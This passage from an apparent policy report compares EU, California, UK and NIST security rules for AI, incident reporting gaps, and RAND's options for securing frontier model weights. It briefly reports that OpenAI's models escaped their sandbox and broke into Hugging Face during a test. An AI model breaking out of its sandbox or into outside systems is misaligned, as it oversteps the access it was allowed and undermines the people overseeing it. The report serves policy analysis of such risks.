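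Safer shared software would also leave many routes to a frontier system open. It would do little about the 12 of RAND's 38 routes that involve recruiting, planting or pressuring people, or gaining physical access to equipment, and it would not have stopped the group that reached Mythos through a contractor's access.

### What the rules cover

Four sets of rules show how differently governments have approached the problem. The two with the clearest legal force deal mainly with frontier developers, and none of the four is limited to the surrounding software.

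The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its security chapter applies to providers of models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, and covers the models and the infrastructure they run on. Signing is voluntary, but the Act itself requires these providers to have adequate cybersecurity, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce these duties. METR (2025), which compared the code with California's law, notes that signatories must have a "state-of-the-art" framework, defined as one that goes beyond best practice.

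Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. These reports could give regulators better data on breaches at frontier developers than anyone has now. Researchers will benefit only if the office publishes the reports or summaries of them.

California's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights. All developers covered by the law must notify the state's emergency office of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.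 OpenAI therefore did not have to report the break-in under this law, although it is one of the best-documented AI incidents of the year.

The definition is just as narrow for theft. If a spy copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to tell California. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, would count any unauthorised copying of the weights or malicious change to them as a critical incident. That would produce much better data on frontier systems, including the tampering that worries Banerjee and Aarne, although developers would still have to detect an incident before they could report it.

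The UK's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, covers far more of the stack. It sets out 13 principles for those who develop, operate or supply data to AI systems. These include securing the supply chain, testing systems and monitoring them in use. The code would apply to the insurer's assistant as well as a frontier model. It is voluntary and creates no central record of incidents.

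NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI has a similarly wide scope. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes it as nonbinding guidance for organisations that develop, buy or rely on AI. According to the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq, NIST took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and planned to follow it with an initial public draft. The profile could help companies record incidents in the same terms, but it doesn't oblige them to share the records.

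| Rule | Status | Layer it protects | Whom it binds | Likely effect on incident data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; enforcement of the underlying duties from August 2026 | Frontier systems | Signatories; the AI Act binds other providers too | Better data for regulators |
| California's frontier law | In force since January 2026 | Frontier systems | Developers of the most powerful models | Little, because few incidents qualify |
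| UK code of practice | Published January 2025 | Both | Nobody; voluntary | Little direct effect |
| NIST profile | Preliminary draft; comments closed January 2026 | Both | Nobody; guidance | More consistent records at best |

If thieves stole a key from the insurer's gateway and ran up a large bill, none of these rules would require the insurer or the gateway's maker to report it. Data protection laws might, but only if the thieves also accessed personal data. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which isn't specific to AI, may help more, because it requires makers of software products to report actively exploited flaws from September 2026. Otherwise, the public will continue to rely on security companies, and on victims who choose to speak, to learn about attacks on surrounding software.

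### Voluntary or mandatory security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, studies seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It describes four ways to improve security at frontier developers.

Congress could require every developer of high-risk models to meet government standards, with inspections, government penetration tests and penalties. Mitch and colleagues expect this to provide the most security, including against foreign states, and to cost the industry most. The government could instead buy AI only from developers that meet its standards, but the standards wouldn't apply to companies willing to give up federal business. The industry could certify its own members, but it might keep the requirements mild so that more companies join. Or developers could regulate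 themselves, with the government helping through intelligence, staff vetting and testing. This would impose the smallest burden, but security would vary between developers.

These ratings are judgements based on other industries, and nobody has tried the stricter options on AI developers. Mitch and colleagues say the choice depends on how policymakers view the danger. If theft would mainly hurt the developer, the developer already has a reason to prevent it, and voluntary help may be enough. The case for compulsion depends on losses to others, which the developer has little reason to prevent.

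The options also differ in what companies would disclose. All three formal regimes include incident reporting, and the government-enforced one adds quarterly risk reports and whistleblower protections. Under self-regulation, the government would learn only what companies chose to share. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where developers and security agencies could exchange information about threats. This might encourage companies to share more but wouldn't require them to.

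A mandatory regime would also need institutions that don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules and found it most specific about overriding state laws (preemption). It was much less specific about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessments. If Congress adopted preemption first, it could weaken California's reporting duty before anything replaced it.

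The table assigns the main measures to the actors best placed to carry them out.

| Actor | Measures | Why this actor |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Protect weights against criminals and insiders now, and start on the isolation and hardware that take years; audit training data; disconnect test machines from the internet; train models to resist planted instructions; pay for repairs to shared software | Nobody else controls the weights, the training data or the tests |
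| Gateway or library maintainer | Keep publishing keys away from other build tools; cancel leaked keys at once; publish signatures and hashes; offer separate keys and spending limits for each application | One mistake can reach thousands of users, who can't see the release process |
| Deploying organisation | Give each assistant only the access it needs; require approval for payments, messages and deletions; fix package versions; cap spending; keep logs | Only the organisation knows which actions and data matter to it |
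| Government | Make theft of and tampering with weights reportable even if nobody is hurt; publish anonymised incident data for both layers; test developers' defences; help fund volunteer maintainers | It can act on losses that fall on people outside the company, and can compel reports |
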